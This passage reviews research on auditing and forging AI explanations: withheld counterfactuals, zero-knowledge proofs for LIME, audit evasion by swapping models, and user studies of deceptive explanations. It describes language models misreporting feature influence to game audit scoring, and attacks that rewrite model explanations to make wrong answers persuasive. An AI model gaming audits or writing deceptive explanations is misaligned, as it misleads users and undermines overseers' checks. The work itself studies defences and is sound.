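Hinns and colleagues played both provider and auditor, using a random forest and income data. They generated counterfactuals for each person by running DiCE with ten random seeds. The provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who reran its code for ten people found closer counterfactuals that it had withheld. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, checking the same ten people revealed nothing, but checking the first 100 revealed eight cases of withholding. If 8% of cases reveal withholding, an auditor who checks ten has a 43% chance of finding none of them. Checking about 36 would give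 a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds of the model and of DiCE, and ran each version on 500 people with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of 100 matched pairs of runs, the counterfactuals needed fewer changes on average with the ban, even though it left DiCE fewer options. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and the ban sometimes kept it from making pointless changes. An auditor therefore can't infer a ban from the average number of changes. Distance and a measure of plausibility also varied too much between seeds to reveal it.

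Counting how often the explanations mention sex would be a more sensitive test. If DiCE would normally change a person's sex in 5% of cases, 500 explanations without such a change would be very unlikely to arise by chance. However, the lender has an innocent excuse, because it is sensible to leave fixed characteristics out of advice when applicants can't change them. Leaving them out also hides discrimination, and an auditor who suspects this can change only the sex on some applications, as in the test for scaffolded models.

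People who have only the explanations can detect almost nothing, even by pooling them. One exception is when the explanations together contradict the provider's description of its model. If a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, the claim must be false.

Hinns and colleagues recommend that each industry agree on standard methods and ranking rules, and that policy restrict which seeds a provider may use. Providers should also state their search limit in steps, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. Rerunning a declared procedure shows that it produces the reported explanation, but not how many other procedures the provider tried first. The provider should therefore have to declare its procedure before it sees the cases.

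### Proving that the agreed procedure ran

Many companies refuse to share their models, so outsiders can't rerun them to check explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to let a customer check a LIME explanation without seeing the model. To make a commitment, the company publishes a short string that reveals nothing about the model's weights and that it can't later match to different weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data used in it.

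For a bank that uses the system, the process is as follows:

1. The bank commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The structure of the model is public, and LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant submits an application together with a random number of their own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function, a fixed formula whose outputs look random. The outputs determine LIME's altered copies.
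4. The bank runs the committed model on the application and on every copy, then fits LIME's surrogate.
5. The bank sends the applicant the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly.
6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the public commitment.

The bank chooses its number before it sees the applicant's, and the applicant never sees the bank's, so neither can control the random copies LIME uses. This stops the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation. The protection fails if the bank controls the applicant's number, for example by generating it in the bank's own app, because the bank can then try as many numbers as it likes.

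Proving every step of the surrogate fit would be slow, so the proof shows only that the result is close to the best possible one. LIME's fit minimises a loss l(w), where w stands for the surrogate's coefficients. Every such problem has a companion problem, called the dual, whose value g(u, v) can never exceed the smallest possible loss. If

l(w) − g(u, v) ≤ ε

then the loss of the bank's surrogate is within ε of the minimum. For example, if the bank's loss is 10.02 and the dual value is 10.00, the true minimum lies somewhere between them. Checking this takes much less work than repeating the search.

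Yadav and colleagues measured the overhead for small neural networks on three datasets about income and credit. They also tested BorderLIME, which looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps with applicants far from the decision boundary, because all of their altered copies may get the same decision, leaving no differences for LIME to explain.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
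|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

An applicant could check such a proof on a phone. At 1.17 minutes each, producing proofs for 10,000 applications a day would take about 195 hours of computing, which would occupy roughly eight servers like the 64-processor machine that Yadav and colleagues used. They did not try splitting the work between processors to speed this up. But their networks had only two layers of 16 units, and a large model would need far more computing because the proof has to cover the model's output on every altered copy.

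They also used only 300 copies per explanation, so the random error is about four times as large as with LIME's default of 5,000. The applicant would get proof that the bank had drawn the copies fairly, but a second fair draw could still give a noticeably different explanation.

The proof shows only that the agreed procedure ran on the committed model, not that the explanation is faithful or the model is fair. LIME's small negative score for "plot" in the film-review example would still come with a valid proof. A bank could commit to a scaffolded model, and every proof would pass. Yadav and colleagues say that stopping a bank from training its model to produce innocent explanations would require a proof of how the bank trained it. A regulator should choose LIME's settings, because a bank could otherwise try hundreds of them on old applications and commit to the most flattering.

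### What outside audits can detect

An auditor who tests decisions directly learns about the model that the company presented, but the company may deploy a different one afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage this could do. In their analysis, the company must keep its decisions on the audited cases and can change all the others. It can always widen the gap between two groups' approval rates by at least

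(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, B is the number of audited cases and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500, and the model approves 300 in the favoured group and 250 in the other. Reversing the 200 rejections in the favoured group and the 250 approvals in the other would widen the gap in approval rates, so N is 450. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the company can still reverse at least 350 of these decisions, which widens the gap by 350/500, or 70 percentage points, from 10 to 80. Even if the auditor checked 400 cases, the company could widen the gap by at least 10 points.

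These figures apply when the auditor picks the most useful cases to check. An auditor who wants a representative sample has less protection. If the 100 cases include 50 from each group, and the gap among them must be within 5 points of the true gap, the company can widen the gap by at least 78.5 points.

The analysis describes a worst case, in which the company can change any individual decision and wants as much unfairness as possible. A real lender would be unlikely to reject almost everyone in one group right after an audit. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression or a neural network, it achieved less unfairness than the theory allows. The auditor also did better by choosing cases near the decision boundary than by choosing at random.

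If the company had to commit to its model before the audit and attach a proof to every later decision, it could not switch to another model without detection. The audit would show whether the model was fair on the tested cases, and the proofs would show that the company was still using it. Both are needed because an audit alone provides little evidence about later decisions, and a company could commit to an unfair model.

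The auditor also has to decide which features to test. Starting with those that the provider reports as important can reward the provider for hiding important features, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They studied language models that report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of an input influenced their answer. An auditor replaces some of these parts a few times, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between the report and the measurement.

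With only a few replacements, the measurement is noisy, so even an honest report usually incurs some penalty. If the auditor tests parts in proportion to their reported influence, it never tests a part with a reported influence of 0, so that part incurs no penalty. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that chose whichever report had the best expected score. It reported no influence for 36.9% of the factors when they did have some. When the auditor ignored the report in choosing what to test, the agent was always honest. Reserving 10% of the tests for parts chosen this way made about 98% of the agent's reporting honest, without increasing the total number of tests.

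However, 10% will not always be enough. Suppose every part has the same true influence Δ, and the auditor makes n replacements per test. Under their scoring formula, honest reporting beats reporting zero for everything only if the reserved share is larger than

(1 − Δ) / (nΔ + 1 − Δ)

With an influence of 0.5, the auditor would have to reserve more than 25% of the tests when using three replacements, but only about 5% when using 20. The smaller share probably worked in the simulation because many parts always or never changed the answer, which leaves no noise to penalise.

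Zhang and colleagues also tested five real language models. The models almost always chose the report with the highest expected payoff when given the payoffs, but did so much less often when given only a description of the audit rule. The experiments did not involve companies. A lender would have a stronger reason to hide a feature than a noisy measurement, because admitting that postcode matters could invite a discrimination claim. An auditor should therefore use some tests to check features that the lender says are unimportant.

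### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use an AI system to give people, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. This applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

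Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right yet, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that its system does not count as high-risk until December 2027.

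The Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues noted in 2022 that only a non-binding part of the regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and that scholars disagreed about whether a right to one existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that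 the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" make it hard to defend an explanation unrelated to the real decision, but they help less against cherry-picking. The court suggested that it could be enough to give people a counterfactual, which tells them how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could claim to have done this by offering a true counterfactual about income while withholding the one about sex.

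As worded, neither the right in Article 86 nor the GDPR requires explanations to be stable or the provider to prove that they are correct. A court might decide that an explanation that changes from one day to the next is not "clear and meaningful", but a claimant would have to argue the point. The trade-secret procedure lets a regulator or court examine the evidence in a dispute, but not as a routine check.

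The Digital Omnibus makes some audits easier. Authorities that enforce equality law can go through the national market surveillance authority to obtain documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. Companies may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, which removes one obstacle to comparing decisions across groups. But this permission doesn't oblige a lender to look for bias.

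## Whether misleading explanations change people's decisions

A misleading explanation does harm only if it changes what the reader does, for example by leading them to dismiss a correct alert or approve a biased model. Testing this requires showing people misleading explanations and comparing their choices with those of people who saw honest explanations or none. Few studies have done this, and several of those measured how much people trusted a system rather than what they decided.

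### Bail rules and film reviews

In one of the first experiments, reported in *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

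They also wrote three explanations of this model, each a short set of if-then rules that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of test cases. Rules that omit race can agree this closely because other features carry much of the same information. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Would deploy the model |
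|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large. The students seem to have read the explanations and responded sensibly to them. They were misled because the explanation left out what they were looking for. They also had no other evidence, whereas a real auditor could ask for the model's decisions broken down by race.

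Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed crowd workers film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the influential words highlighted. In some cases, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the false one. After each review, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. Across 3,500 answers from 140 people, the average rating was 3.74 for the classifier's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones (p = 0.008).

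On average, the workers leaned towards agreeing with labels that the text usually contradicted, which is odd because they could read the reviews. The highlights may have persuaded them, or many may have read carelessly, even though Schneider and colleagues had removed 60 people who answered too fast or gave the same answer every time. No group saw reversed labels without highlights, so the experiment can't separate these two causes.

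### Persuasive explanations from language models

LIME and SHAP produce scores, but a language model can write an argument for why an answer is right. That argument may have little to do with how the model reached the answer, so an attacker can change the argument without changing the answer, for instance with software that rewrites the text before it reaches the user. The attack doesn't alter the model's computation or depend on sampling noise. If a suspicious user asked for the explanation ten times, the wording might vary, but every version would support the same wrong answer.

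*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how well misleading explanations persuade people. The 205 participants, recruited from a US university and a crowd-work site, each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and each had an argument for it written by a language model. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

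To a sample question about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, the AI answers "upward movement of the epiglottis", which is wrong because the epiglottis folds down. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid over the airway and cites a well-known physiology textbook. Most of this is true, and a reader who remembers that the epiglottis covers the airway could easily miss the word "upward".

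Fan and colleagues varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. The best-rated combination scored 0.91 points higher than valid explanations of right answers. That figure is probably too high, because the top result among 126 combinations, with an average of about 45 ratings each, is likely to owe something to chance. But it is plausible that the explanations that worked best were generally those that sounded like an expert.

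In the main result, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison covers only the 65% of ratings that participants based mainly on the explanation. It excludes ratings from people who recognised an error from their own knowledge and gave that as their reason. Across all ratings, trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, so participants trusted wrong answers slightly less.

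The averages also hide large differences between questions:

| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |
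| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

The attack was weak on easy questions and in the last three subjects, where trust fell by more than a point. It was also weak against people who relied on their own knowledge, whose average trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while those with a bachelor's or master's degree rated wrong answers almost 0.6 points lower.

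In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Persuasive framing might explain this if only the wrong answers had it, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. One passage describes the valid explanations as using the same template, while another describes them as having no framing strategy.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell as people detected more attacks in a row, from 4.1 after one detection to about 2 after ten. But they counted any rating of 3 or below as a detection. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is probably a harsh rater who will give a low eleventh rating too, so the drop is weak evidence that exposure to attacks makes people more sceptical.

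The biggest limitation is that nobody had to make a decision. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the participants were convinced and the other half were not. The two cases would lead to very different numbers of wrong decisions. The survey asked people how much they trusted the explanation, but some may have rated how well it was written instead.

### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

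People may accept a wrong answer simply because an AI gave it, so to measure the effect of the explanation, researchers need a group that sees the same wrong answer without an explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. Participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their rating. About half of the 1,192 participants rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia.

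A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, which was about 30% of the total effect.

These explanations made factual claims as well as framing the facts. One supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood with a claim participants couldn't look up during the task, about a nationwide bus tour. Danry and colleagues had also generated several explanations per statement and kept the better ones, as an attacker probably would. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those that did, a difference about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation.

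Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive than the truth.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring decisions. They recorded the answers 308 participants gave to difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Participants followed the AI more often when it explained its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

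How much an explanation matters also depends on what people can work out alone. The 2025 paper *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little to what they could already see. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that false explanations worked best on harder questions. Honest explanations are most useful, and forged ones most dangerous, when readers can't judge the case alone.

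### Professional moderators and security analysts

The best evidence about professionals comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlights marking the target and type of abuse. In each third, 10% of the posts were harmless but presented as violations, and another 10% were real violations with a wrong explanation. The researchers had edited the wrong explanations to make the errors less obvious.

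Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts or on those with wrong explanations. Highlights saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while quoting the rule saved no time. Calabrese and colleagues contrast the accuracy result with an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

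The result is reassuring about false accusations, but it doesn't cover the attack that a writer of abusive posts would want, because no abusive post came with an explanation that made it look innocent. A wrong explanation of a real violation also does little harm, since a moderator who believes it will still remove the post.

There is much less evidence about security analysts. A search found no experiment in which analysts or auditors made decisions after seeing forged explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how displays of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) measured how accurately 12 analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts. But it compared four styles of explanation, not honest explanations with forged ones,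 and the analysts made only 48 judgments per style.

The missing experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of real threats when they see honest explanations and 20% when they see forged ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 200 judgments per condition, or somewhat more because one analyst's judgments resemble each other. Twelve analysts could provide about 200 if each judged around 17 real threats in each condition, mixed with ordinary false alarms.

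No one has run that test yet, but there are reasons to expect analysts to do better than crowd workers and reasons to expect them to do worse. Analysts know more about their subject, and knowledge was the strongest protection in Fan and colleagues' data. They can also check an explanation against logs or code. If a written explanation attributes a login to the company's own network, the log will show whether that is true.

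Checking helps less when the explanation is true but misleading. If a malware author manipulates the explanation so that it lists an app's web connection as the reason for an alert, the analyst can confirm that the connection exists and may then be more confident that the alert is a false alarm.

Analysts also face conditions that make deception easier. In many of the experiments, at least half of the AI's answers were wrong, whereas an analyst may rarely or never have seen a forged explanation. Many of the alerts analysts handle are false alarms, so an innocent explanation fits what they expect. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes an attack in which the model confirms a mistake the expert has already made. The paper is theoretical and includes no user study, but a tired analyst about to close an alert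 seems like a natural target.

Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert will notice a wrong output or explanation unless the case is ambiguous. This is probably too optimistic for security work, because an analyst can be an expert on malware and still not know which features a particular detector relies on.

### Warnings, uncertainty displays and evidence links

**Warnings** haven't worked well so far. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, yet 70% and 88% of the two groups who saw misleading ones would have deployed the model. Without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning helped a little, but it clearly didn't help enough. They also didn't tell the students that a model can use race even when its explanation never mentions it, and a warning that specific might work better.

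In the university operations centre described earlier, Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the AI assistant's limits and told them to treat its output as support for their own judgment. The analysts still reused its output in most of their reports, but the study had no unbriefed group for comparison.

**Uncertainty displays** vary in whether they help people rely on a language model appropriately, according to earlier experiments summarised by Kim and colleagues. An attacker who writes a false explanation can also write the statement of confidence that goes with it. Fan and colleagues included admissions of uncertainty among their persuasion techniques. A confidence figure is therefore useful only if it comes from a part of the system that the attacker doesn't control.

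**Evidence links** did better. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, although explanations had a stronger effect on right answers. Fan and colleagues found instead that citations made wrong answers more convincing. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' participants could open the source, while Fan and colleagues' participants saw only a reference in the text. A link protects people only if they click on it, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely did. Fan and colleagues suggest having software check every citation and number and label the ones it can't verify, but they haven't tested this.

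People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This helps when the error is unintentional, but an attacker can remove the contradictions. Even without an attacker, only three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

**Letting people ask their own questions** is promising but barely tested. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students a tool that could show how the bail model treated defendants of different races, and only one would have deployed the model. With so few people, the true share who would deploy it could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. The tool gave accurate answers, but one supplied by a dishonest provider might not.

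Another option is to **show evidence on both sides**. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool for investigating intrusion alerts, gives analysts evidence for and against each type of event without recommending one. This could make analysts less likely to decide based on a single forged reason, though an attacker who controls the evidence could manipulate both lists. The paper also warns that measures such as delaying the AI's recommendation can lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little.

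### Readers who ignore explanations

Many readers may not use explanations. When Calabrese and colleagues surveyed their moderators, 12% said they had ignored the quoted policy rules and 80% said they had looked at them only when in doubt, while 60% said they had used the highlights consistently. In security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists obstacles to using explanations: they fit poorly into analysts' tools, don't match the concepts analysts work with, and slow down live investigations.

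Readers who ignore forged explanations don't benefit from honest ones either. Suppose honest explanations would correct 20 mistakes a month if analysts always followed them, and forged ones would cause two. If analysts follow only a tenth of each kind, the benefit falls to two corrections a month and the harm to one extra mistake every five months. A team that finds its analysts aren't swayed by forged explanations should check whether honest ones help them.

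Some people may feel reassured just because an explanation exists, without reading it. They would then trust the system too much, but an attacker would gain little by changing the content, since an honest explanation would reassure them just as well. The law students' willingness to deploy the model, however, depended on which features the explanation mentioned.

The most worrying habit is reading explanations only when in doubt. An analyst who is unsure about 50 of 1,000 alerts might read the explanations for only those 50. Forged explanations then can't affect decisions on the other 950, but the analyst has the least knowledge to weigh against them in the 50 unsure cases. Laboratory studies are poorly suited to measuring this habit because they usually show people an explanation and ask about it. Fan and colleagues' participants had to rate every explanation, so the results are better evidence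 about people who read explanations than about how many people read them.
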